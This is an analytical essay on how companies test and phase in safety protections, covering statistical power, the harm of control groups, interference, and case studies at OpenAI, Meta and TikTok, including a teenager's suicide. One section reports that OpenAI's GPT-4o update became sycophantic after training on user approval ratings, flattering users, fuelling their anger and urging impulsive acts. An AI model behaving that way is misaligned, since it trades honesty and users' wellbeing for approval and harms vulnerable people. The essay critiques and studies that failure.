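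This makes planning harder, because the company has to guess the base rate. In Bosomprah's example, a trial with 1,840 children and 339 expected cases of malaria has 90 percent power to detect a vaccine that prevents 30 percent of cases. If malaria is half as common as expected, the power drops to 63 percent. Clinical researchers often deal with this by running a trial until a set number of events has occurred, whatever the number of patients.

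A very large service has the opposite problem, because it can easily leave more users unprotected than the test requires. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*. A test needing 9.4 million user-weeks would involve just over 1 percent of those users for one week. If a service of that size instead split all its users evenly for a week, the control group would suffer about 2,000 extra harms at the rates above, compared with 24 in the smaller test.

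### Counting exposures instead of injuries

The formula applies to any event, including a mild one. Suppose a certain kind of harmful post leads to one injury per 1,000 exposures. Ten injuries per million user-weeks then correspond to 10,000 exposures, and a test of whether a filter halves exposure needs only about 4,700 user-weeks per group. The test still results in 24 extra events, but these are exposures rather than injuries, and together they would be expected to cause 0.024 injuries. This thousandfold reduction in harm is probably the main reason why anyone can test such protections at all.

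Measuring exposures instead of injuries works only if the filter reduces both by the same fraction. If the filter catches the milder half of the posts and misses the worst, exposure halves while injuries hardly change. Kaur borrows a condition from medicine, where a substitute measurement counts as evidence about an illness only if it predicts that illness in the patients concerned. Checking this requires data on injuries, so a company can't avoid collecting them entirely, but it can rely on evidence from other sources and earlier changes.

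OpenAI uses a substitute for counting injuries: the rate of responses about suicide and self-harm that fall short of its guidelines. It estimated that safeguards and a model update in 2025 cut this rate by 65 percent in real use, but nobody knows how many injuries the change prevented. Applying the guidelines also takes judgment, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

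Hammad and colleagues explain that random classification errors usually make the two groups look more alike. Suppose the control group has 100 real exposures and the protected group has 50, and a classifier wrongly adds 100 to each. The company then counts 200 and 150, so the reduction appears to be 25 percent instead of 50. Detecting the smaller reduction takes about 55 extra exposures instead of 24. The saving from counting exposures is so large that this increase hardly matters, unless the company mistakes the apparent reduction for the real one.

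### The cost of delay

The extra harms in a control group are one case of a more general cost. For any period in which some users lack a working protection,

harm from delay = unprotected users × harm prevented per user-week × weeks

This includes people who are not in the test and are waiting for its result. The next table uses the chatbot with 10 million weekly users and a protection that cuts a harm from 10 to 5 per million user-weeks. It shows what it takes to reach the same standard of proof with different shares of users protected.

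| Share of users protected during the test | Time needed | Extra harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 weeks | About 790 |
| 50% | Just under 1 week | About 24 |
| 90% | 3.3 weeks | About 17 |
| 99% | 32 weeks | About 16 |

The 1 percent canary is by far the worst, because it leaves 9.9 million people unprotected for four months. Protecting 99 percent results in the fewest harms but takes twice as long as protecting 1 percent. The expression 1/(q(1 − q)) gives both splits the same precision because it assumes that both groups are equally noisy. When harms are rare, however, the count is noisier in the group that suffers more of them.

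Keeping a control group unprotected after the test is complete leads to further harm. With 90 percent of users protected, the remaining million suffer about 5 extra harms a week. The company has its answer after 17 extra harms, but if it leaves the arrangement in place for a year, the total is 260. A week in which nobody has the protection, perhaps because a committee has yet to meet, leads to 50 extra harms, about twice as many as the entire evenly split test.

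The 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power are conventions that take no account of who is harmed. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018), a paper on marketing experiments, proposes choosing the size of a test by weighing the number of customers who get the worse version during it against the number who would get it afterwards if the company chose wrongly. This method often leads to much smaller tests than the conventional standard does, and the company then simply picks the version that did better.

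How large the test should be depends on how many people the decision will affect. Suppose, in the chatbot example, that the company has no idea which of two versions is safer and expects them to differ by about 5 harms per million user-weeks. Feit and Berman's formula gives roughly 1.7 million user-weeks per group if the choice will stand for four weeks, and 6.8 million if it will stand for a year, which is more than the conventional 4.7 million. But a company seldom knows so little about a protection, since its engineers built it expecting it to work. Feit and Berman show that a small control group makes sense when there is good reason to expect one version to do better.

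### Slow harms and harms that fall on few people

The calculations so far treat a million people observed for one week as equivalent to 10,000 people observed for a hundred weeks. But if a harm takes six weeks to develop, observing 4.7 million users for one week will not reveal it. Chatbots may cause such slow harms. OpenAI lists long conversations among the situations in which its safeguards can fall short, and some people's reliance on a chatbot may build up over months. A large service can't solve this problem by observing more users. It has to keep a control group for longer, and the downsides of doing so grow each week.

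The formula assumes that harms occur independently, but one person may be harassed every day while thousands never are. If each affected user suffers five incidents, 47 incidents affect only nine or ten people, and chance can easily put a few more of them in one group than the other. The test then needs five times as many user-weeks and results in about 118 extra incidents instead of 24. *Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events* acknowledges that planning a trial around repeated events requires strong assumptions about how they arise.

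A company can count affected people instead of incidents. This avoids treating repeated incidents against one person as independent, but it counts someone harassed once the same as someone harassed daily. With either measure, a test large enough to detect the average effect will usually be too small to show whether the protection helps the few users at greatest risk.

### When one user's version affects another user

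Every calculation above assumes that a person's risk depends only on which version that person gets. This is often false on a social platform, because an unprotected user can still harass a protected one. Statisticians call this problem "interference", and it can hide a real effect or create a false one.

Suppose half of a platform's users get a filter that blocks half of the abusive messages they try to send. If everyone receives messages equally from both halves, abuse falls by a quarter for everyone. Both groups receive the same amount of abuse, so comparing what they receive shows no effect.

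Now suppose the filter covers what people receive, and abusers redirect each blocked message to someone without the filter. If each group used to receive 100 abusive messages, the protected group now gets 50 and the control group 150. The test shows a two-thirds reduction, although the total hasn't changed. The control group is also worse off than before the test, so the company can't claim that it merely left those users as they were. Abusers can also look for accounts, regions or products that still run the weaker version.

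A trial in Nigeria shows how hard such effects are to measure. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 users of X who had engaged with hate speech against Nigerian ethnic groups. Over 20 weeks, people in the treatment group could receive advertisements in which Nigerian celebrities asked them to stop posting hate. To account for interference between users, they grouped people who often mentioned one another into clusters and assigned whole clusters at random. They then switched each person's assignment with a probability of 18 percent, so that some untreated people had mostly treated contacts.

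Hate posts fell by 2.5 percent in the treatment group as a whole. Fewer than half of its members were shown an advertisement, and among those who were, the estimated reduction was 5.5 percent. About three-quarters of the effect lasted through the following four months. Total posting also fell, by 4.6 percent, so people may have posted less hate partly because they posted less of everything. The researchers found no significant effect among the half of users whose posts had been most hateful beforehand.

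Jahani and colleagues also found no sign that participants influenced one another, but participants had little chance to, since only about 3 percent of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants. So the researchers looked at 400 people outside the trial whose posts participants had often shared. For each additional percentage point of such a person's audience in the treatment group, hate reposts fell by 2.9 percent among participants and by 2.1 percent among people outside the trial. The evidence for the drop outside the trial is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 7.5 percent of the time. The evidence was firmer that outsiders who had previously shared this person's hate posts stopped doing so. The researchers suspect that X's ranking system showed the posts to fewer people once treated users shared them less.

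If that is right, the 2.5 percent difference between the two groups misses part of the benefit, because some of it went to people in neither group. The trial could detect such a small change because hate posts are common. By the formula above, proving a 2.5 percent reduction in a serious injury would mean about 620 extra injuries. The trial measured only posts, not what happened to the people they targeted.

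*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) uses simulated ride-hailing data to examine whether a guardrail metric can still protect a vulnerable group under interference. In the simulation, a company pays drivers extra to work in some zones of a city, which can draw them away from neighboring zones where passengers already wait longest. The guardrail limits how many trips those underserved zones may lose. Kim and colleagues built the simulation from 3.1 million real trips in New York, but chose the size of the payments' effects themselves.

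In the scenario where only underserved zones lost trips to their neighbors, a simple rule accepted any plan whose estimated loss was within the limit. The true loss exceeded the limit in 16 percent of its choices, partly because a company that picks the most attractive of several plans tends to pick one whose risks it has underestimated. Kim and colleagues' method subtracts a margin for chance and another for error in estimating conditions the company has rarely observed. With this method, the true loss exceeded the limit in only 0.06 percent of choices, but the method gained fewer trips overall and selected no plan in about a quarter of the simulations.

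The method works only if the company knows which zones affect which. In simulations where losses followed passengers' journeys between distant zones but the method accounted only for adjacent ones, more than half of its choices broke the limit. More data can make this worse, because the margin allowed for chance shrinks while the error from the wrong map stays the same. A social platform would need an equally good map of who can reach whom, including abusers who are trying not to be found. When the results are too uncertain, the method keeps the current policy, which for a new protection means leaving everyone with the weaker version.

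## Which measurements decide, and how can they mislead?

A test can include enough people, run for long enough and avoid interference, and still favor the less safe version. This happens when the company measures how much people like a product or how long they stay, and the harm lowers neither. Adding more users to the test then makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### How OpenAI released a sycophantic model

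In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The problem began in training, where OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy down.

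OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the update, using fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

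OpenAI's offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they had no measurement to weigh against the favorable results. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a fuller account. OpenAI built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH clearly won the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's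 tone objected that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and gave too much praise.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, people inside OpenAI had correctly identified the problem before the launch, but no rule required the company to consider their finding when deciding whether to launch.

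The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Complaints started right away. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and, late on Sunday, changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update went from a small test to all users in two days, which left little time to notice a problem that OpenAI took two more days to recognize.

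The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Like the missing search box at Microsoft News, a fault that both versions share doesn't show up in an A/B test. A company could release a series of updates, each slightly more flattering than the last, and every one could win its A/B test.

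### Why the results looked good

OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of ratings in an A/B test. A model that had learned to collect approval without being more helpful would do well on both, so the test was a poor check on the training.

Averages also hide harm to a few people. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in a thousand, and all of those users then rate every answer thumbs-down. If they rate answers as often as everyone else, overall approval falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a gain of one point among the other users would more than offset it. But some of the people harmed would probably raise the figures, since someone whose delusion a chatbot confirms may well give the answer a thumbs-up and come back the next day.

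Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases make daily return look like a doubtful sign of success, though they are not evidence about HH in particular, which was the default for only a few days. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adds to that doubt. It followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a company can't tell from rising usage whether its users are doing well.

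The length of the test matters too, because a compliment may be pleasant once and irritating by the fiftieth time. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would do less for people who become dependent on the chatbot and stay satisfied.

A few days later, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users volunteer for an early "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI has since published results that reflect part of this change. In its live experiments with GPT-5.3 Instant,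 it counted undesirable responses about self-harm, a measure of harm that the tests of HH appear to have lacked.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. In August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default, and outside experts found it safer than GPT-4o in conversations about mental health, but some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Many returning users do find it useful, but the return rate also rose for HH.

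### What Meta weighed when it delayed protections for teenagers

Safety and use conflicted more openly at Meta, where several protections for teenagers on Instagram threatened to reduce the number of people using the app or the time they spent on it. The evidence about these decisions is uneven and includes forecasts, experiments, and claims by people suing the company.

In September 2024, Instagram began automatically putting all teenagers into private accounts that limit who can contact them. The main source for the claim that Meta could have acted years earlier is *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. In *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, Senator Brian Schatz's office describes an allegation from the unsealed court documents that Meta considered the change in 2019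 and dropped it after finding that it would "likely smash engagement".

The best-known figure is a forecast. According to *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary by the campaign group The Tech Oversight Project, Meta's growth team had concluded by 2020 that private accounts would reduce Instagram's monthly teenage users by 1.5 million a year. The Western Journal, a news site, quotes the plaintiffs' claim that Meta knew the change would also have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day.

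Over a year, that comes to almost 2 billion unwanted interactions, or about 1,300 for each teenager whom Meta expected to lose. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the plaintiffs chose both numbers from a large body of internal material, and both estimate what would have happened under a policy that Meta had not adopted. An "unwanted interaction" could also be anything from an annoying message to an approach by a predator. Still, the ratio suggests that Meta would have had to put a very high value on keeping a user, or a very low one on preventing an unwanted interaction, to think the delay worthwhile.

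Meta disputes how the plaintiffs describe the evidence. According to a news summary by AllMind AI, the company replied that it already had protective default settings for under-16s before 2024. If those settings made most younger teenagers' accounts private, the long delay mainly affected older teenagers.

**Hidden likes.** Meta ran experiments on Project Daisy, which it announced in November 2019 as a way to relieve teenagers' anxiety about how many likes their posts received. People could still see the count on their own posts, but not on anyone else's. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard University working paper, reconstructs the tests from documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. The table gives the changes Meta measured, with their margins of error.

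| Measurement | Instagram | Facebook (Australia only) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.23% (± 2.29) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (± 0.19) | −0.29% (± 0.27) |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% (± 0.30) | −0.43% (± 0.31) |
| Share of ads in the feed that people clicked | −0.61% (± 0.32) | −0.20% (± 0.27) |

On Instagram, the true loss of revenue could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9 percent, and engagement fell both among teenagers and overall. The Facebook test was too imprecise to show whether revenue rose or fell, since its result fits anything from a loss of about 2.5 percent to a gain of about 2 percent.

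The evidence of benefit was softer. People cared less about likes, and those who tried the feature reported "positive impacts on themselves, and on others". They also found it harder to spot popular posts, which some of them missed. Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics were enthusiastic about it, but they called the case for it "a judgment call".

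They recommended dropping Daisy, which hid likes, on Facebook, where older users had little anxiety about likes. Teenagers on Facebook had responded much as they did on Instagram, but they made up only about 5 percent of its users. If hiding likes reduced anxiety by a fifth among teenagers and did nothing for anyone else, the average across all users would fall by 1 percent. To know whether a protection helps teenagers, a company has to measure its effect on them separately. Facebook could also have launched Daisy for teenagers alone.

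Instagram was due to introduce Daisy, a feature that hid like counts, in March 2020. A later internal document discussed whether to launch it with adjustments or block it because it missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram launched Daisy in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on, explaining that hidden likes had helped some people and annoyed others. That is a fair reason to offer a choice, but it doesn't explain why the default for teenagers should be the version that made them more anxious.

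Instagram's "Take a Break" feature prompts people to pause for ten minutes after a long session. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified about it in August 2026 at a trial in Oakland, California, in which four states accused Meta of designing features that addict children. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's opt-in tools against excessive use.

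Volichenko's team argued for turning the reminder on by default for younger teenagers. He explained the refusal by saying, "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Those metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products. He also told the jury that colleagues feared large declines because several levels of leadership would have to explain them to their superiors.

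This is one former employee's account of why others said no, and the decline he described was feared rather than measured in an experiment. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected in court to the focus on a single feature and said Meta launches many safety features and tries to improve them over time. Meta did make break reminders the default for teenagers when it introduced teen accounts in 2024.

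Time spent is a poor guardrail metric for a break reminder, just as page views are for a self-harm filter. A break reminder that works reduces time spent, so a company that rejects any feature with that effect will accept only the reminders that users ignore.

### How the trial ended

The jury never decided whether Meta had acted unlawfully, because the company settled with 47 states on August 26, about a week after the trial began (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The company said it wanted "to get this right for parents and teens" and had worked with the states to set a new standard for the industry.

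Two months earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had refused to dismiss the states' claims before trial because too many facts were in dispute (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The ruling let the case proceed without deciding who was right. In a separate case about one young woman, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable earlier in 2026 and awarded her $6 million.

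The settlement takes some of these decisions away from Meta's product teams. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a ban on showing like counts to anyone under 18, which goes further than the default Meta declined to adopt in 2021. Users under 18 also get a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift.

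### Why engagement still belongs in the test

Engagement deserves some weight, because a safeguard that drives people to a less careful service does not protect them and may expose them to more harm than before.

The size of this risk depends on how many people leave and where they go. Suppose a protection reduces the rate of harm by a fraction r among those who stay. A fraction a of users leave for a service where the rate of harm is k times the old rate, with k at least 1. Total harm is then (1 − a)(1 − r) + ak times what it was before, which is an improvement as long as

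a < r / (r + k − 1)

If the protection halves the harm and the other service is twice as dangerous as the old version, total harm falls unless more than a third of users leave. If only 1 percent leave, the other service would have to be about 50 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. The limit is much lower for a weak protection. A protection that cuts each remaining user's harm by 1 percent raises total harm if just over 0.5 percent of users leave for a service three times as dangerous. The formula treats everyone as equally at risk, so the limit is also lower if the most vulnerable people are the first to leave.

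People can also stay and turn the protection off. If a break reminder halved some harm among those who used it, and two in 1,000 teenagers did, the total harm would fall by about 0.1 percent. Defaults greatly affect how many people use a protection. Meta reports that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 have kept the restrictions of its teen accounts. That is partly because under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure doesn't show that 97 percent are happy with them. If 97 percent of teenagers used the break reminder, the total harm would fall by almost half.

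Falling engagement can also be the first sign that a safeguard is hurting the wrong people. Someone whose harmless conversation was cut off by a filter may leave without complaining, and a teenager who posts artwork may lose an audience when the account becomes private. These are harms even if nobody records them. To distinguish them from the safeguard's intended effect, a company can have people review a random sample of its interventions, then check whether usage fell mainly after correct or mistaken ones.

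A policy that makes users safer may even increase engagement over a long enough period. The federal court's order quotes a 2023 Instagram presentation in which teenagers who said that social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. This comes from a survey, so it doesn't prove that reducing problematic use would keep them. But it suggests that Meta's forecasts of lost users were incomplete if they counted the users a protection would drive away but not those who would otherwise have quit because of the harm.

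### Making a measure of harm decisive

In the final decisions on both HH and Project Daisy, people had to weigh precise figures against impressions. The remedy is to decide before the test which measure of harm matters, how much change is acceptable and what to do in response to each result. The timing matters because once the engagement figures are in, everyone involved knows how much engagement a strict rule would lose.

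For an ordinary update, such as a new version of a chatbot, harm should be a guardrail metric, as in Spotify's rule, so that the update ships only if the test shows that harm rose by no more than a set margin. This is stricter than requiring that the test find no significant increase in harm, because a small test seldom finds anything significant.

Suppose reviewers judge 5 percent of the current model's answers to be sycophantic, and the company releases an update only if it can rule out an increase of more than 1 percentage point. With 500 independently sampled answers from each version, the one-sided 95 percent margin of error is about 2.3 points, so the company doesn't release the update even if the two versions score the same. With 5,000 answers each, the margin is about 0.7 points, and the update passes if the measured increase is below about 0.3 points. Under this rule, a test that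 is too small or doesn't measure sycophancy holds up the release.

For a change that tightens a safety policy, the metrics take the opposite roles. Reduction in harm is the success metric and engagement is the guardrail. The company sets the acceptable loss of engagement before the test, perhaps using the formula above. If the result for harm is unclear but earlier evidence suggests that the protection works, the company should release it.

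How well the rule works also depends on the incentives of the people who apply it. According to Volichenko, leaders at Meta expected to be held accountable for a fall in usage, but he didn't mention similar accountability for harm that continued because a protection stayed off. A company could require anyone who rejects a protection to record how much harm they expect as a result, and the company could later check that estimate.

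Under the settlement, an independent auditor will assess how effective Meta's safety features are, and can take concerns to the states' attorneys general. Meta must also respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content. That target is clear and fixed in advance, but it measures only speed, so a hasty refusal to act counts as much as a correct decision to remove a post.

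The agreement also addresses the fear of losing users to rivals. The daily limit drops from two hours to one if other platforms accept similar terms. Ortutay and Chan report that about 30 percent of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting such measures and paying a matching sum. This brings k in the formula closer to 1, so a teenager who leaves Instagram is less likely to end up somewhere with weaker protection.

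Measures chosen in advance cover only the harms somebody anticipated. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with HH that its release tests could not detect, so a company also needs a way for testers' judgment to stop a launch. It can ask testers to record their objections before they see the A/B results, and name the person who may overrule them, provided that person gives written reasons. Testers will sometimes delay a good update over a matter of taste. For an ordinary update, the delay is usually a few days, whereas OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers released a sycophantic model to hundreds of millions of people.

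## How do social platforms test and phase in protections?

Platforms differ in which users they make wait for a new protection. Google tries new features with a small, narrow group first and expands them later, according to the Pixel Envy commentary *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*. When the feature is a protection, this leaves nearly everyone with the weaker version at first. Meta has released protections for teenagers one group of countries at a time, but it turned on emergency measures for everyone at once around an election. TikTok gave most of its US users a new filter and withheld it from the rest for months.

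### By country, and all at once

Meta launched Teen Accounts, Instagram's private accounts for teenagers, on September 17, 2024. Then and over the following year, it announced who would get them and when.

| Teenagers | When Meta applied the accounts | Wait after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| New Instagram users in the US, UK, Canada and Australia | From the first day | None |
| Existing Instagram users in those countries | Over the next 60 days | Up to two months |
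| Instagram users in the European Union | Planned for later in 2024 | Up to three and a half months |
| Instagram users elsewhere | From January 2025 | At least three and a half months |
| Facebook and Messenger users in the first four countries | From April 2025 | Almost seven months |
| Facebook and Messenger users elsewhere | From September 2025 | About a year |

Meta introduced the accounts by country and app, so whole populations had to wait for them. Some of the delay may have had ordinary causes, such as translation or different laws on age and parental consent. But countries differ in so many ways that comparing those with the accounts to those without them is a poor way to measure how well the accounts work. The waits were short compared with the years that Meta, according to the school districts suing it, delayed making teenagers' accounts private.

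Releasing a protection by country has one advantage over assigning it at random. If Meta had protected a random half of British teenagers, an adult looking for a teenager to message could have turned to one in the unprotected half, perhaps at the same school. Protecting the whole country at once prevents this, although the adult can still look abroad.

Facebook applied its emergency measures for the 2020 US presidential election to all users at once. Employees called them "break glass" measures, after the instruction on a fire alarm. The New York Times reported that, in the days after the vote, Facebook gave more weight in its feed to internal ratings of publishers' quality, which made established news outlets more prominent. An A/B test of that change would have made little sense. False claims about a vote count spread from user to user, so people with the safer feed would still have seen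 claims shared by people without it. The danger might also have passed before the test produced results.

Facebook later withdrew many of the measures. Former employee Frances Haugen accused it of doing so as soon as the election was over. The company replied that it had kept the measures it still needed through February 2021. There is a better case for withdrawing an emergency measure gradually than for introducing one gradually, because withdrawing it loosens protections. Facebook could have turned the measures off for a small random group first and checked whether the harmful posts came back.

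Turning on a protection for everyone can also spoil other tests. During the election, academic researchers working with Meta were comparing Facebook's normal feed with one that showed posts in chronological order. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the emergency measures had changed the normal feed partway through. The control group therefore spent part of the experiment with more protections than usual.

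TikTok has also run more conventional tests of protections. It built a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day, and found in tests that average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) describes the state lawsuit that these figures come from. Such a test is valuable because it shows that a protection barely works, which also means that the people without the tool lost very little. But a company has to act on the result, and the state alleges that TikTok did not revisit the issue. One project manager wrote that the tool's goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and if that was the goal, the small drop in use was no reason to change the tool.

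### TikTok's filter and the people who did not get it

TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) explains that the app's main feed, For You, chooses videos for each user based on signals such as likes, follows and videos watched. A user who lingers on sad videos can therefore end up with more and more of them, which TikTok's staff call a filter bubble.

TikTok knew by 2021 that its feed could fill with depressing videos. That year, The Wall Street Journal set up more than 100 automated accounts to study the feed and programmed one to engage with posts about depression. Within about 36 minutes, 93 percent of the videos that account received were about sad subjects. In October, senators questioned TikTok about the danger at a public hearing.

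In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups. Engadget's *TikTok will switch up For You recommendations to avoid 'repetitive patterns'* quoted the company as saying that some videos could be "problematic if viewed in clusters". The new filter was meant to break up these clusters without banning the videos.

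Most of what the public knows about the test comes from an internal TikTok document from March 2023, which Olivia Carville described in Bloomberg Businessweek on August 4, 2026. The blog post *The Headline Shook Me*, from No One Planned This, reproduces her article in full. The document is under court seal, so outsiders can't check the quotations, but TikTok has not denied that the test took place and told Businessweek that it was routine.

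According to the document, TikTok had given the filter to 90 percent of its US users by early 2022. The other 10 percent, including minors, stayed on the old version as a holdout, which TikTok calls a backtest. Bloomberg puts that group at about 15 million people.

TikTok's staff called the decision "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the filter affected core metrics, including the number of people who use the app each day, a figure that investors watch closely. TikTok told Businessweek that it had used the test to evaluate whether safety changes were working as intended. Both explanations can be true, since a company can use the same control group to measure harm and usage. But if staff had to balance safety against measuring daily use, they understood that the measurement meant giving up some safety.

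The senators who later wrote to TikTok accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but objected that the company seemed "fixated" on whether the filter would reduce engagement (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

### Was the holdout larger than it needed to be?

Giving the filter to 90 percent of users protected far more people than a small canary release would have. Pixel Envy infers from the split that TikTok already thought the filter was promising and withheld it from the other 10 percent only to validate it. That seems likely, and it makes the length of the test harder to defend. The document describes tests on the same users lasting six months or a year. TikTok's holdout was also twice the size of LinkedIn's typical holdout.

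Withholding a filter from 10 percent of users for a year produces as many unprotected user-weeks as withholding it from everyone for 5.2 weeks. For a six-month holdout, the equivalent is 2.6 weeks. But a holdout concentrates the exposure on one-tenth of users, which is worse if harm builds up with repetition, the concern that led to the filter.

TikTok could have detected a meaningful change in daily use with a much smaller group held back from the filter. Suppose it had 150 million US users, as Bloomberg's figure implies, and 60 percent of them opened the app on a given day. With 10 percent held back, a single day's comparison would measure the filter's effect to within about 0.026 percentage points, or 40,000 daily users. With 1 percent held back, the margin would be about 0.08 points, or 120,000 daily users. TikTok had no obvious need to detect a smaller loss than that before deciding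 to protect people from runs of videos about self-harm.

A long test is easier to justify than a large one. If the feed became less absorbing, users might leave slowly over months, and a week of data would not show this. TikTok might also have wanted separate results for particular groups, which takes more users, but neither reason obviously requires 15 million.

A former TikTok trust and safety team leader who worked there when the test began told Businessweek that he hadn't known about it. He agreed that such tests are common in the industry, but he thought the control group was much too large and that TikTok should have left out minors and dangerous content such as videos about suicide. TikTok did not address those points directly, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*.

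### The review of one teenager's account

TikTok's staff wrote the 2023 document about a single user, a 16-year-old boy from New York State who died by suicide in February 2022. The company does not normally examine individual users' viewing histories, but it did so after Businessweek asked about the boy for an earlier article. Members of its safety and algorithm teams reconstructed what he had watched and summarized it in 14 pages, which TikTok circulated to ten teams.

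They found that TikTok's system had randomly selected his account for the backtest on January 25, 2022. As a result, they wrote, the company's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design". His account had received repetitive videos about suicide, self-harm and depression, especially just before his death. Many of his searches were for sports and comedy, but he had also searched for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, which the staff thought had probably prompted the feed to send him similar content.

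The staff examined 7,563 videos that TikTok served him in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They put 73 percent, about 5,500, in a group with common themes that did not break TikTok's rules. The group ranged from accounts by people who had survived a suicide attempt to videos about suicide awareness, mental health struggles and breakups. Many of these videos might be harmless or even helpful on their own. The filter was designed for this kind of material, which becomes a problem through repetition.

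Almost 10 percent of the videos, or roughly 750, broke TikTok's rules against promoting or normalizing suicide and self-harm. The holdout does not account for those, because the rules banned them from every feed, with or without the new filter. TikTok's ordinary moderation had also failed. In 2023, members of Congress asked TikTok to list cases in which algorithmic A/B tests had harmed users. The company answered that its guidelines apply to everyone, including people in tests. The rules did apply to everyone, but two months earlier TikTok's staff had counted hundreds of violations in one test user's feed.

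This does not establish that the experiment caused the boy's death. TikTok has not published how much the filter reduced such runs of videos for the 90 percent who had it, so nobody outside the company can estimate how different his feed would have been with it, and nobody can know how he would have responded. In any group of 15 million people, some will die by suicide within a year, whichever version of an app they use. Comparing the two groups' death rates would help, but a platform rarely learns that a user has died, let alone why.

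TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe use of its platform had caused users to take their own lives. It did not mention the backtest or the review. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that TikTok built a filter to reduce a danger it had publicly acknowledged, deliberately withheld it from this user, and later found that his feed contained what the filter was supposed to break up.

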